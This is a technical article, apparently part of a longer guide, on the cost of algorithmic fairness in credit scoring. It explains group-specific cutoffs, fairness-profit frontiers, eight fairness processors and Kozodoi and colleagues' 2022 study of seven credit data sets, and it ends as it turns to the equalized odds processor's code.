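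The first reductions in the gap cost this little only for a lender that starts at the most profitable cutoff. A lender that starts elsewhere may even increase its profit by narrowing the gap. Suppose the lender in the example had used a cutoff of 0.55 for everyone, earning a profit of 0.1300 with a gap of 36.7 points. Lowering the cutoff for group B to 0.50 would narrow the gap to 28.3 points and raise profit to 0.1321. Profit rises because the original cutoff was too strict, and the lender could earn still more by lowering it for group A too.

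### One cutoff for both groups

A lender that has to use a shared cutoff pays far more to narrow the gap. Lowering the cutoff narrows it a little, because group B has more applicants just below 0.5 than group A does. But the lender also has to approve unprofitable applicants in A, which offsets part of the reduction, so it has to lower the cutoff further. In this example, any reduction made by lowering a shared cutoff costs 16 times as much as the same reduction with separate cutoffs. Halving the gap this way requires a cutoff of 0.25 and costs 62.5% of profit.

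Raising the shared cutoff costs the lender slightly less, but it hurts both groups. The gap first grows, reaching 40 points at a cutoff of 0.6, where the lender approves nobody in group B, and then shrinks as the lender refuses more of group A. At a cutoff of 0.833, the gap is half its original size, but the lender refuses all of group B and 83% of group A and has lost about 48% of its profit. To close the gap completely, the lender has to refuse everyone or approve everyone, and approving everyone would lose money.

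A rule that ignores group membership can also use more than one approval range. The lender could approve applicants whose probability of repayment is between 0.44 and 0.60, refuse those between 0.60 and 0.73, and approve those above 0.73. This also halves the gap but costs only 19%. It works because nobody in group B has a probability above 0.60, so the refusals in the middle range fall entirely on group A. The score therefore acts as a proxy for group membership. A lender would probably struggle to justify this rule to the applicants refused in that range, because they are more likely to repay than some of those it approved.

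A flexible model can learn similar workarounds during training. In the example from Wilms and Heitz, a model learned different cutoffs without seeing the protected attribute. It was trained on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model treated both groups alike when training put most weight on accuracy. With more weight on closing the gap, it in effect lowered the cutoff for one group and raised it for the other, though less sharply than explicit cutoffs would have.

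### Why group-specific cutoffs are optimal

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the idea of adjusting cutoffs by group after training a model. Its method uses only an existing score and group membership to make decisions that satisfy equal opportunity or separation. If the score is the best possible prediction from the available data, the adjustment also gives the best possible fair rule, so the lender gains nothing by retraining the model with a fairness requirement.

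Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved a more general version while studying which defendants US courts should detain before trial. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule applies one cutoff to everybody. If detention rates must be equal across groups, either for all defendants or only for those who would not commit a violent crime, the best rule uses a separate cutoff for each group. This still holds if the rates only have to be approximately equal.

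Suppose a lender must have equal approval rates and approves 37.5% of each group. It earns the most by approving the 37.5% of each group who are most likely to repay, which means setting a minimum repayment probability for each group. These cutoffs differ because repayment probabilities are distributed differently in each group.

A single cutoff can detain more of one group than another even when both have the same average risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which this happens because one group has more people at the high-risk end. They conclude that common fairness criteria conflict with another idea of equality, that everyone should face the same standard. Using separate cutoffs to equalize detention rates in data from Broward County, Florida, would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%.

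Rolf and colleagues proved that as a lender tightens its limit on the gap in approval rates between two groups, the cutoff for the group with the lower approval rate falls, the other group's cutoff rises, and neither reverses direction. The lender always uses the whole gap it is allowed. It sets the cutoffs so that approving one more percent of the lower-approval group would lose as much as approving one more percent of the other group would gain.

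This is equivalent to paying the lender a bonus for each loan to one group and charging it for each loan to the other. In the example, a bonus of 0.25 for each loan to B lowers the break-even for B to 0.375, since 2 × 0.375 − 1 + 0.25 = 0. A charge of 0.25 for each loan to A raises the break-even for A to 0.625. A lender that cared only about profit would then choose equal approval rates. A bonus and a charge of 0.125 each would lead it to halve the gap.

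The cutoffs that Rolf and colleagues calculated from the Federal Reserve's credit score data moved in the predicted directions, with small irregularities because the scores were discrete.

The best cutoffs also depend on the sizes of the groups. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives a formula for a break-even of 0.5. Each cutoff moves away from 0.5 by t / (2 × the group's share of the population), in opposite directions, where a larger t gives a smaller gap. With equal groups, both cutoffs move by t, so the cutoffs in the example are symmetric around 0.5. If group B were only 10% of applicants, its cutoff would move nine times as far as A's. Full parity would then require cutoffs of about 0.52 for A and 0.31 for B, and would cost only 2.8% of profit because the lender would change few decisions in the large group.

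In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), a single number likewise sets both cutoffs under several other criteria, including equal opportunity. The lender uses the smallest adjustment that keeps the gap within a given limit.

### The whole frontier

Wilms and Heitz extended these results from particular criteria to almost any fairness score based on one average per group, such as its approval rate or its average benefit from the decisions. Their theorem covers Rawlsian scores as well as every point on the frontier, from no fairness requirement to complete equality. They considered every rule that uses the available information, including rules that approve applicants at random, and found that each rule on the frontier uses a fixed cutoff for each group.

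The proof starts with a single group and a rule that is not a cutoff. It then moves approvals from one score level to another so that the group's average stays the same but profit rises.

Suppose the lender approves ten applicants with a repayment probability of 0.55 but refuses ten in the same group with a repayment probability of 0.70. Swapping them keeps the approval rate the same and adds 10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 3 to expected profit. If the fairness score counts only approvals of people who would repay, the swap must keep the expected number of approved repayers the same instead. The lender could replace 14 approved applicants whose repayment probability is 0.50 with 10 refused applicants whose repayment probability is 0.70. Both sets contain 7 expected repayers, but the first contains 7 expected defaulters and the second only 3, so expected profit rises by 4.

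The same trick works on a lottery. If the lender approves half of the applicants at 0.55 and half of those at 0.70, it can shift approvals from the lower level to the higher. The improvements run out only when the rule is a cutoff. (If many applicants have exactly the same score, the lender may still need a lottery among those at the cutoff.)

The second step combines the groups. If a rule on the frontier used anything but a cutoff in some group, the lender could switch that group to a cutoff with the same average. This would raise profit without changing the fairness score, so the original rule couldn't have been on the frontier.

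No model that uses the same information can do better than this frontier, however the lender trains it. The frontier's position depends only on what the lender and borrowers gain or lose, how large the groups are, and how repayment probabilities are distributed within them. A lender can move beyond it only with new information about applicants. Lenders have to estimate the probabilities, and Rolf and colleagues proved that the frontier reachable with estimated scores never lies above the one for exact scores.

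### When the frontier refuses the safest borrowers

Most of the cutoffs discussed so far are lower bounds, meaning the lender approves everyone above them. Wilms and Heitz found that the frontier can also include upper-bound cutoffs, where the lender approves only the applicants in a group who are less likely to repay.

In the paper's example, the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.33. A repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a default is worth −1, so a loan helps a borrower on average only if theirs is above 0.5. The average repayment probability is 0.45 in the first group and 0.625 in the second. The fairness score is the difference between the groups' average benefits, and a smaller difference is fairer.

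The second group benefits more from lending, and the lender can shrink this difference by making that group worse off. At first it does this by approving more of the group's riskiest applicants, whom the loans will probably harm. When the difference falls to 0.18, the lender approves everyone in the second group and everyone above a cutoff of 0.42 in the first.

To go further, the lender has to start refusing people in the second group, and refusing the safest borrowers costs it the least profit per unit of benefit they lose. Refusing someone who is certain to repay takes away 1 unit of benefit and costs the lender 1 unit of profit. Refusing someone with a 0.7 probability of repaying takes away 0.4 units of benefit and costs 0.55 units of profit, or about 1.4 per unit of benefit. The lender therefore starts by refusing the people most likely to repay and works down. Wilms and Heitz found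 that, at complete equality, this earns much more than the best pair of lower-bound cutoffs.

Upper bounds can arise in their framework when approval helps some applicants and harms others, depending on their probability of repaying. The earlier welfare example, which assigns 1 to a repaid loan and −2 to a default, meets this condition. Equal approval rates and equal opportunity do not, because under these criteria every approval of an eligible person counts as a benefit.

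*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) showed that sufficiency can lead to upper bounds for a different reason. Suppose 90% of one group would repay if the lender approved everyone in it, but the lender wants 80% of approved applicants in each group to repay. The lender can only lower the first group's repayment rate to 80% by refusing that group's safest applicants.

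Few people would call such a rule fair, because it penalizes applicants for being reliable. Some researchers describe it as cherry-picking. The egalitarian score seems more to blame than the optimization, since a Rawlsian score does not improve when the better-off group is harmed.

### Do lotteries help?

Gupta and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about random decisions. They compared ordinary cutoffs with rules in which an applicant's chance of approval rises smoothly with their score, so two people with the same score may get different decisions. Under the egalitarian measure, the random rules often gave a better frontier.

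Each frontier can be scored by the share of the area between the worst and ideal outcomes that it covers, where 1 is perfect. On simulated credit data, randomizing raised this share from 0.26 to 0.47 for shared rules and from 0.82 to 0.87 for group-specific ones. On the Home Credit data, it raised the share from 0.02 to 0.31 for shared rules, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 for group-specific ones. Under the Rawlsian measure, randomizing made almost no difference on either data set.

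The two papers are compatible because they allow different sets of rules. Wilms and Heitz assume that the lender can treat each group separately, so their theorem doesn't apply to shared rules. With a shared cutoff, lotteries can help. In the two-group example, halving the gap with a shared cutoff cost 48%. If the lender tossed a coin for each applicant and applied a cutoff of 0.40 on heads and about 0.93 on tails, it would get the same gap at a cost of 43%. Gupta and colleagues' geometric explanation is that a coin toss between two rules earns the average of their profits, with a gap no larger than the average of their gaps, so it can fill in any dent in the frontier. In the example, the frontier had a dent only when the cutoff was shared.

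For group-specific rules, the difference is that Gupta and colleagues' fixed cutoffs are all lower bounds, which approve only applicants above a given probability of repaying. In their simulated credit data, a loan helps a borrower only if that probability is above 5/16, or 31%, while the lender profits from anyone above about 1.5%. Under these conditions, Wilms and Heitz's frontier may need an upper bound, which approves only applicants below a given probability. A lottery can then do better than a lower bound, but the best upper bound will do at least as well as the lottery.

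To see why, take a group whose probabilities range evenly from 0.2 to 1, with the same gains and losses as in Wilms and Heitz's example. Approving everyone gives the group an average benefit of 0.20. Suppose the lender wants to cut that to 0.10 to match a worse-off group:

| Rule for the group | Average benefit | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Approve only those above 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
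| Approve half at random | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Approve only those below 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The lottery doubles the profit of the lower bound, which is the kind of improvement Gupta and colleagues found. The upper bound triples it.

Lotteries therefore help most when a lender must use the same rule for everyone. But they treat identical applicants differently, and Gupta and colleagues don't recommend them unconditionally. A lender that used a lottery would need to justify it and make it auditable.

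### Equalizing two error rates at once

Wilms and Heitz's theorem has a major limit for credit scoring because it covers only a single fairness score and so can't handle separation, which involves two error rates.

A cutoff gives each group one pair of error rates, and the lender may be unable to find cutoffs that give both groups the same pair. Hardt and colleagues showed that the best rule for equalizing both error rates may therefore have to decide some applications at random, even if the lender can set a separate cutoff for each group. Equal opportunity doesn't require randomizing, because it equalizes only one error rate, which the lender can do by moving the cutoffs.

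In the two-group example, the cutoffs of 0.625 and 0.375 happen to satisfy equal opportunity as well as independence, since they approve 61% of would-be repayers in each group. But they violate separation, because they approve 14% of would-be defaulters in A and 27% in B. The lender can tell good and bad risks apart more easily in A, where repayment probabilities vary more. To satisfy separation, it has to make its decisions about A as inaccurate as its decisions about B, which can be costly.

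The most profitable way to equalize approval rates between the groups, among both repayers and defaulters, is to use a cutoff of 0.39 for group B, approve a random 19% of group A regardless of score, and approve the rest of group A only if they score above 0.72. The lender then approves about 57% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in each group. This costs 40% of its profit, compared with 15.6% for independence or equal opportunity.

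A lender that measured separation with SP, the single number that Kozodoi and colleagues use, would lose much less profit. Fixed cutoffs of about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B would bring SP to zero and reduce profit by 10%. But the lender would still approve repayers in A 8 points more often than repayers in B, and defaulters in B 8 points more often than defaulters in A, because these two gaps cancel out in SP.

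## Methods that generate the models on a frontier

A real lender doesn't know anyone's true probability of repaying, so it can't calculate its frontier directly. It has to train many models on past loans, measure each model's profit and gap on a hold-out sample, and discard the dominated ones.

Luck can distort the frontier even on a hold-out sample. If a lender tests 200 equally good scorecards, some will look more profitable or fairer than they are by chance, and those will end up on the frontier. The lender can correct for this by choosing the models on one set of held-out loans and reporting their results on another. Kozodoi and colleagues used the same test loans for both steps, so their frontiers probably look a little better than a lender could achieve.

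### Eight fairness processors

A lender can generate fairer candidates with a fairness processor, which changes the training data, the training itself or the finished model's outputs. Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight of them on credit data:

| Processor | When it acts | Criterion | Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | before training | independence | none | – |
| Disparate impact remover | before training | independence | repair level λ | 0.5 to 1 |
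| Prejudice remover | during training | independence | penalty weight η | 1 to 150 |
| Adversarial debiasing | during training | separation | adversary weight α | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Meta fair algorithm | during training | any of the three | bound on the ratio between groups | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Reject option classification | after training | independence or separation | allowed gap | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Equalized odds processor | after training | separation | none | – |
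| Group-wise Platt scaling | after training | sufficiency | none | – |

A processor with no adjustable setting gives one model for each type of scorecard. With the others, a lender can trace out a curve by training a model at each of many settings. Kozodoi and colleagues instead picked the setting whose model earned the most on validation data. Their frontiers combine the resulting models across processors, types of scorecard and subsets of the training data.

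### Before training

Reweighing gives some past loans more influence than others, so that group membership no longer predicts repayment in the training data. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is

weight = (group's share of loans × outcome's share of loans) / share of loans with both

Suppose the 100 applicants in the earlier example were all past borrowers, so that 50 of the 60 older ones and 30 of the 40 younger ones repaid. Older borrowers who repaid get a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.96, and younger borrowers who repaid get 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 1.07. The full set of weights changes the totals like this:

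| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 × 0.96 = 48 | 10 × 1.20 = 12 |
| Younger | 30 × 1.07 = 32 | 10 × 0.80 = 8 |

Both groups now repay 80% of the time. Kozodoi and colleagues use these weights to randomly sample a new training set, then train an ordinary scorecard on it. (Their worked example gives 0.18 / 0.12 as 0.9, but the weight should be 1.5.) The scorecard may still approve the groups at different rates, because features such as income can differ between them.

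*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the disparate impact remover, which changes the features. It takes each person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the value at that rank in a distribution halfway between the groups. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with a score of 500 is two standard deviations above the male average, so his score becomes 625. A woman needs an original score of 750 to reach 625.

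The setting λ controls how far each value moves:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ at 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5.

Although this processor acts before training, it can have the same effect as group-specific cutoffs. A rule that approves everyone with a fully repaired score above 550 requires an original score above 450 from men and 650 from women. The lender also has to know each new applicant's group to repair their data. The method only works on features with a natural order. It repairs them one at a time, so combinations of features may still reveal the group.

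### During training

The prejudice remover adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes, which becomes prediction error + η × PI. The prejudice index, PI, measures how much the model's predictions reveal about group membership:

PI = Σ P(ŷ, a) × ln[P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) × P(a))]

Here ŷ is the predicted outcome, a is the group, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Kozodoi and colleagues write the formula with the actual outcome, but this version uses ŷ because training can change only the predictions. The index is zero when both groups get positive predictions equally often.

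For the earlier lender, which approved 80% of older and 55% of younger applicants, the index is 0.035. Halving the gap, by approving 75% of older and 62.5% of younger applicants, reduces the index to 0.009, about a quarter of its earlier value. The penalty weakens as the gap narrows, so raising η tends to shrink the gap without quite closing it.

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts repayment, and the other, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) adjust the first model at each step to make its own predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate. The parameter α sets the weight on the second goal.

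The fairness criterion depends on the adversary's inputs. If the adversary receives only the prediction, training pushes the predictor towards independence. If it also receives whether the applicant repaid, training pushes the predictor towards separation, because the prediction must then add no information about the group beyond what repayment already gives. Training the adversary only on people who repaid gives equal opportunity.

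Zhang and colleagues tried to achieve separation on the Adult data set, a collection of US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Both gaps nearly vanished, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But high-earning women gained almost nothing. The gap in false negative rates closed because the model now missed more high-earning men.

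Training was also unstable. It tended to get stuck on models closer to independence than to separation until Zhang and colleagues raised α gradually. They warn that training quickly diverges with poor settings.

A simpler test on simulated data used independence as the fairness goal and included each person's group as an input to the predictor. Ordinary training put a weight of 0.7 on the group. Adversarial training changed it to −0.6, which offset the difference between the groups in the other input. This was again equivalent to a group-specific cutoff.

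The meta fair algorithm uses a constraint instead of a penalty. It minimizes prediction error while keeping the ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's rate at or above σ. The rate can be the approval rate or, for example, the repayment rate among approved applicants. For the earlier lender, the ratio of approval rates is 55 / 80 = 0.69, so a σ of 0.8 would force the lender to change its decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues list settings of only 0.05 to 0.30, under the name "fairness penalty". If these are values of σ, even the strictest one allows one group's rate to be as low as 30% of the other's, so it would rarely constrain a scorecard.

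### After training

Reject option classification changes decisions only where the model is least certain. With a limit θ of 0.6, it approves applicants in the disadvantaged group who score between 0.4 and 0.6 and refuses other applicants in that range. This amounts to a cutoff of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other.

In the earlier two-group example, a θ of 0.625 would give exactly the best cutoffs for equal approval rates, 0.375 and 0.625, because the groups are the same size and the break-even probability is 0.5. With unequal groups, the best cutoffs move by different amounts, so a symmetric region costs the lender more than necessary. Kozodoi and colleagues used a version that searches over 100 cutoffs and 50 region widths, within a chosen limit on the gap.

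The equalized odds processor, from Hardt and colleagues, finds a pair of error rates that the lender can achieve in both groups. For each group, it first plots the approval rate among repayers against the approval rate among defaulters at every cutoff, which gives the group's ROC curve. The lender can also reach points between and below those on the curve by choosing randomly between cutoffs, so each group has a region of attainable points. Exact separation requires both groups to be at the same point, so the processor picks the best point where their regions overlap.

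Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, added a tolerance r to this method. Each group can have its own point, as long as neither error rate differs between groups by more than r. The best pair of points is then the solution to a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the two-group example, even a modest tolerance cuts the cost sharply:

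| Largest gap allowed in either error rate | Cost | Lottery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40% | yes |
| 5 points | 22% | yes |
| 10 points | 9% | no |

Group-wise Platt scaling converts scores into repayment probabilities by fitting a separate logistic curve to each group's past repayments. It is meant to achieve sufficiency and can widen the approval gap. Suppose applicants with a raw score of 0.60 repay 70% of the time if they are older and 45% of the time if they are younger. A lender with a break-even repayment probability of 0.51 would approve all of these applicants using raw scores, but only the older ones after scaling.

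### Choosing which models to try

The simplest way to search for good trade-offs is to combine the two aims into one number, such as profit − w × gap, and find the best model for each of several weights w. The prejudice remover works like this, with prediction error in place of profit. The drawback is that a weighted sum can miss models in a dent, or concave stretch, of the frontier. Take three invented models:

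| Model | Profit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 20 |
| Y | 4.2 | 10 |
| Z | 4.0 | 0 |

None of X, Y and Z dominates another. But Y scores higher than X only if w is above 0.08, and higher than Z only if w is below 0.02, so no weight selects Y. This happens because Y lies below the straight line between X and Z, which has a profit of 4.5 at a gap of 10. A lender that could toss a coin between X and Z would do better than with Y, but one that has to use a single model might want Y.

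Capping the gap avoids this problem. The most profitable model with a gap of at most 10 is Y, and repeating the search with other caps traces out the rest of the frontier. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, did this with a logistic scorecard for 20,000 simulated borrowers. They measured both aims with information value, which compares how two sets of people are spread across score ranges:

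information value = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

p and q are the shares of each set that fall in a given range. Comparing repayers with defaulters shows how well the scorecard predicts, and comparing two demographic groups shows how differently it scores them. Sudjianto and Burakov maximized the information value for default under nine caps on the information value for group membership. Tightening the cap reduced predictive power slightly at first and much more later. Some of their points may fall short of the true frontier. They say their method reliably finds the best scorecard because the objective is convex, but convexity guarantees this only when minimizing a quantity, and they are maximizing one.

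A lender that already has a good score can test a grid of cutoff pairs without retraining anything. This relies on the theorem that the best rules use one cutoff per group. Wilms and Heitz test M lower bounds and M upper bounds for each group, which gives 2M × 2M rules for two groups, or four million when M is 1,000. The number rises steeply with more groups, and four groups with just 100 lower bounds each give 100 million combinations. The lender needs only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group to locate the frontier, but it needs individual predictions to apply a rule from it.

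Evolutionary search can explore models as well as cutoffs. A common version, NSGA-II, starts with random candidates, such as different settings for a learning algorithm, and measures each on both aims. It ranks the non-dominated candidates first, then those that only the first set dominates, and so on. It keeps the best-ranked candidates, giving preference to those in sparsely covered parts of the frontier, and mixes and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas applied this approach to accuracy and fairness in 2021. The method needs no weights and can find models in a dent in the frontier, but it may test thousands of candidates on the same data, which makes it more likely that some score well by luck.

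Stochastic multi-gradient descent adjusts a model's weights directly. For each small random batch of data, it calculates how to change the weights to improve each aim, then combines the changes into a step that improves both where possible. Running this from many starting points and discarding dominated models gives a frontier.

### The cutoff grid against multi-gradient descent

Wilms and Heitz used the Adult data to compare a cutoff grid with Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient method. Both methods trained models on 5,000 people without the protected attribute as an input. For the grid, Wilms and Heitz fitted a logistic regression and tested 100 × 100 pairs of cutoffs on 40,222 other people. The grid's frontier clearly dominated the multi-gradient frontier on accuracy and the gap in positive predictions between groups.

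The grid had an advantage because it used group membership to set the cutoffs, but it also did better at the most accurate point, where both methods treated the groups alike. Wilms and Heitz attribute this to the multi-gradient model's lack of a sharp cutoff, since the share of people with a positive prediction rose gradually with estimated probability instead of jumping from 0 to 1. However, they used the logistic regression's estimates to judge both models, so the gradual rise may only mean that the two models ranked people differently. They also picked the best cutoff pairs on the test data, though this probably mattered little with so many cases.

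The multi-gradient model is the one from the earlier census example that learned group-specific cutoffs without group membership as an input. A complicated training method may therefore approximate what a simple adjustment does directly.

### Does post-processing beat the alternatives?

Cruz and Hardt tested this idea on a much larger scale. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because researchers usually made it equalize error rates exactly while other methods only narrowed the gaps, and because the methods often started from models of different quality.

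The tolerance r solves the first problem, and a step called unprocessing solves the second. Suppose a fairness method gives 78% accuracy with a 5-point gap, while an ordinary model gives 80% with a 20-point gap, so neither dominates the other. Unprocessing keeps the fairness method's scores but chooses new cutoffs for each group purely for accuracy. If accuracy rises only to 79%, the ordinary model probably has better scores, and adjusting its cutoffs should give more than 78% accuracy at a 5-point gap.

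For their main experiment, Cruz and Hardt used five tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income or employment. Each task had 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. They combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods, trained 1,000 models per task, and set aside separate data for choosing models and testing them. For each task, they took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness, and adjusted its cutoffs to reach different gaps in error rates between groups.

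On every task, this one model's frontier dominated or matched those of all 1,000 other models, within the margin of error. The result also held in the other experiments, which included a health survey and brought the total to 11,000 models. Methods that change the training data generally did worst, while two methods that change the training process came closest to this frontier.

Still, on three of the five tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be part of the reason, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

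The benchmark has limited relevance to lending because it measured accuracy instead of profit, included no credit data, and tested only one of the eight processors above, equalized odds. It also assumes that the decision-maker can use group membership to set cutoffs.

Kozodoi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on credit data. Methods that act during training offered the best balance, and the equalized odds processor did badly. But their comparison has both of the problems that Cruz and Hardt describe. Their equalized odds processor had no tolerance, and they averaged its results over four types of scorecard, while each method that acts during training used its own model.

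Later research gives post-processing some support. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits in-training methods into two steps, ordinary training and an adjustment that uses only the model's predictions and the fairness requirement. The two-step versions matched the originals almost exactly. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that two in-training methods gave better trade-offs than its own method for changing the data, which fits Cruz and Hardt's ranking of those two approaches.

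*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes methods that act during training as typically giving the best trade-off, because they optimize accuracy and fairness together. Hardt and colleagues' earlier result implies that this advantage disappears if the scores are already the best possible.

### Fitting the cutoffs

Group-specific cutoffs can increase disparities between groups if the lender fits them on the same records that trained the model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard cutoff-fitting tool this way in eight evaluations, two of them on loans. It worked badly for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. When one forest predicted students' results in mathematics, adjusting the cutoffs increased the gap between the sexes from 0.235 to 0.363. The forest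 had fitted its training records perfectly, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new records. When Narla fitted the cutoffs on held-out records instead, the gap fell to 0.007.

Small groups can also make a good adjustment look harmful. In a test on criminal justice data, one racial group had only one member in the test set, so its rate could only be 0% or 100%. Across the evaluations, the adjustment narrowed 9 of the 14 largest gaps, or 13 of the 14 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records.

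The results on Lending Club loans show how a change of objective can distort the cost of fairness. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was close to 1, but only because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4%. The actual default rate was 20%.

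The original model used an ordinary cutoff, while the tool maximized balanced accuracy, which gives repayers and defaulters equal weight however rare defaults are. As Narla acknowledges, the comparison mixes the effect of the fairness requirement with that of the new objective. To isolate the requirement's effect, a lender would have to compare models optimized for the same objective with and without the requirement.

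## The 2022 study of seven credit data sets

Most tests of fairness processors measure the loss of accuracy, but Kozodoi and colleagues measured the loss of profit in a 2022 paper in the *European Journal of Operational Research*. The earlier figures come from their results on seven credit data sets, where partly closing the gap between young and older applicants cost about 5% of profit and fully closing it cost more than 35%. These results also gave the equalized odds processor its poor reputation, which probably has more to do with the software than with the idea of adjusting decisions after training.

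### Data and design

The smallest data set covers 1,000 German loans from the 1970s, and the largest covers 307,511 applicants to Home Credit. Kozodoi and colleagues took the data from public archives and data-science competitions, among other sources. They split the applicants in each set at age 25, and the younger group made up between 2% and 20% of the total.

They held back 40% of each data set as test loans and divided the other 60% into five parts. They then trained each model five times, leaving out a different part for validation each time. The ordinary scorecards used logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

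The five processors that act before or after training can work with any of the four model types, while the three that act during training each have their own model. Under this design, each data set yields 5 × 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 115 models from the processors, plus 4 × 5 = 20 unconstrained models.

Kozodoi and colleagues chose each processor's setting only for its profit on the validation loans, which favored weak settings. A prejudice remover's penalty can range from 1 to 150, and the most profitable penalty will often be one that has little effect.

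Across the models, profit had a correlation of 0.80 with AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks applicants. AUC is therefore a rough guide to profit, but it leaves about a third of the variation in profit unexplained. As discussed earlier, the independence gap and SP, the study's single number for separation, had a correlation of 0.95, so a lender that narrowed one usually narrowed the other.

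### Average results for the processors

The averages below compare four of the processors with the unconstrained model. The last column applies each average to the earlier example of older and younger applicants, where SP was 0.21.

| Processor | Profit | Separation | SP, starting from 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | 4.28% lower | 9.41% better | 0.19 |
| Reweighing | 23.04% lower | 61.24% better | 0.08 |
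| Reject option classification | 30.71% lower | 74.55% better | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds processor | 59.73% lower | 11.08% worse | 0.23 |

The prejudice remover lost the least profit, but it also did little for fairness. It gave up 0.45% of profit for each 1% improvement in separation, compared with 0.38% for reweighing and 0.41% for reject option classification. Its cost per 1% should have been far lower than theirs, because the first reductions in a gap normally cost the least. If costs rose with the square of the improvement, as in the earlier two-group example, reweighing's result would imply a cost of about 0.5% of profit for the prejudice remover's 9.41% improvement, but the actual cost was eight times that.

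The averages also combine very different results across data sets. The appendix shows that the prejudice remover earned more than the unconstrained model on five of the seven. If each data set counts equally, an average loss of 4.28% means that the losses on the other two must add up to at least 30%. Percentage changes can be this large when the baseline profit is small, as on Home Credit, where one cent per euro is 27% of the reported profit.

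One likely reason a fairness requirement could raise profit is that the prejudice remover is a form of logistic regression, while the baseline combines four types of scorecard, some of which may have suited the data less well.

### How the frontiers were drawn

For each data set, Kozodoi and colleagues plotted every model's profit against its SP on the test loans, then kept the models that no other model dominated. Neighboring points on the resulting frontier might come from different methods, such as a random forest with reject option classification and a prejudice remover. The frontier therefore shows what a lender could have achieved by trying every model and choosing among them after seeing the test results.

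Along these frontiers, getting SP below 0.2 cost at most 0.01 in profit per euro lent, or 4.91% of profit on average, while getting it to zero cost more than 35% of profit. A limit of 0.2 is fairly loose. The lender in the example approves 88% of older repayers and only 67% of younger ones, yet its SP of 0.21 nearly meets the limit.

The average results for the processors lie well inside the frontiers. Reweighing and reject option classification greatly improved separation but lost 23% and 31% of profit on average, several times the cost of the partial reduction on the frontier. The averages are worse because they include every type of scorecard, even those that work poorly with a given processor, while the frontier includes only the best.

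Suppose the best unconstrained model earns 0.20 per euro, and applying one processor to four scorecards gives profits of 0.19, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.10, all with the same SP. The average profit is 0.15, which is 25% less than the unconstrained model earns, but the frontier includes only the model that earns 0.19, which is 5% less. A lender that picks one processor and one type of scorecard without comparing alternatives should expect a loss closer to the 25% average.

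The high cost of reducing SP to zero is harder to explain, because the young group is so small. If a lender approves young people less readily, it can bring SP to zero by lowering the cutoff for them alone. If a tenth of applicants are young and a fifth of those would default, even approving all of them would cost at most 0.275 × 0.02 = 0.0055 per euro requested in extra defaults. That is less than the 0.01 that Kozodoi and colleagues give as the maximum cost of getting SP below 0.2.

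None of the processors in the study had this option. Reject option classification, for instance, moves both groups' cutoffs by the same amount, which is wasteful when one group is so small. The study also left out the even simpler rule of approving everyone, which makes SP exactly zero and, as the earlier calculation for Home Credit showed, can earn far more than the reported profit. The 35% cost of reducing SP to zero is therefore specific to the models tested, and a lender with other options might pay much less.

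### Why the equalized odds processor did so badly

Surprisingly, the equalized odds processor made separation worse, even though it is designed specifically to improve it. The code seems to explain much of this. The standard version is IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), part of the free toolkit AI Fairness 360. Kozodoi and colleagues used a customized copy of the toolkit, so some details may differ.

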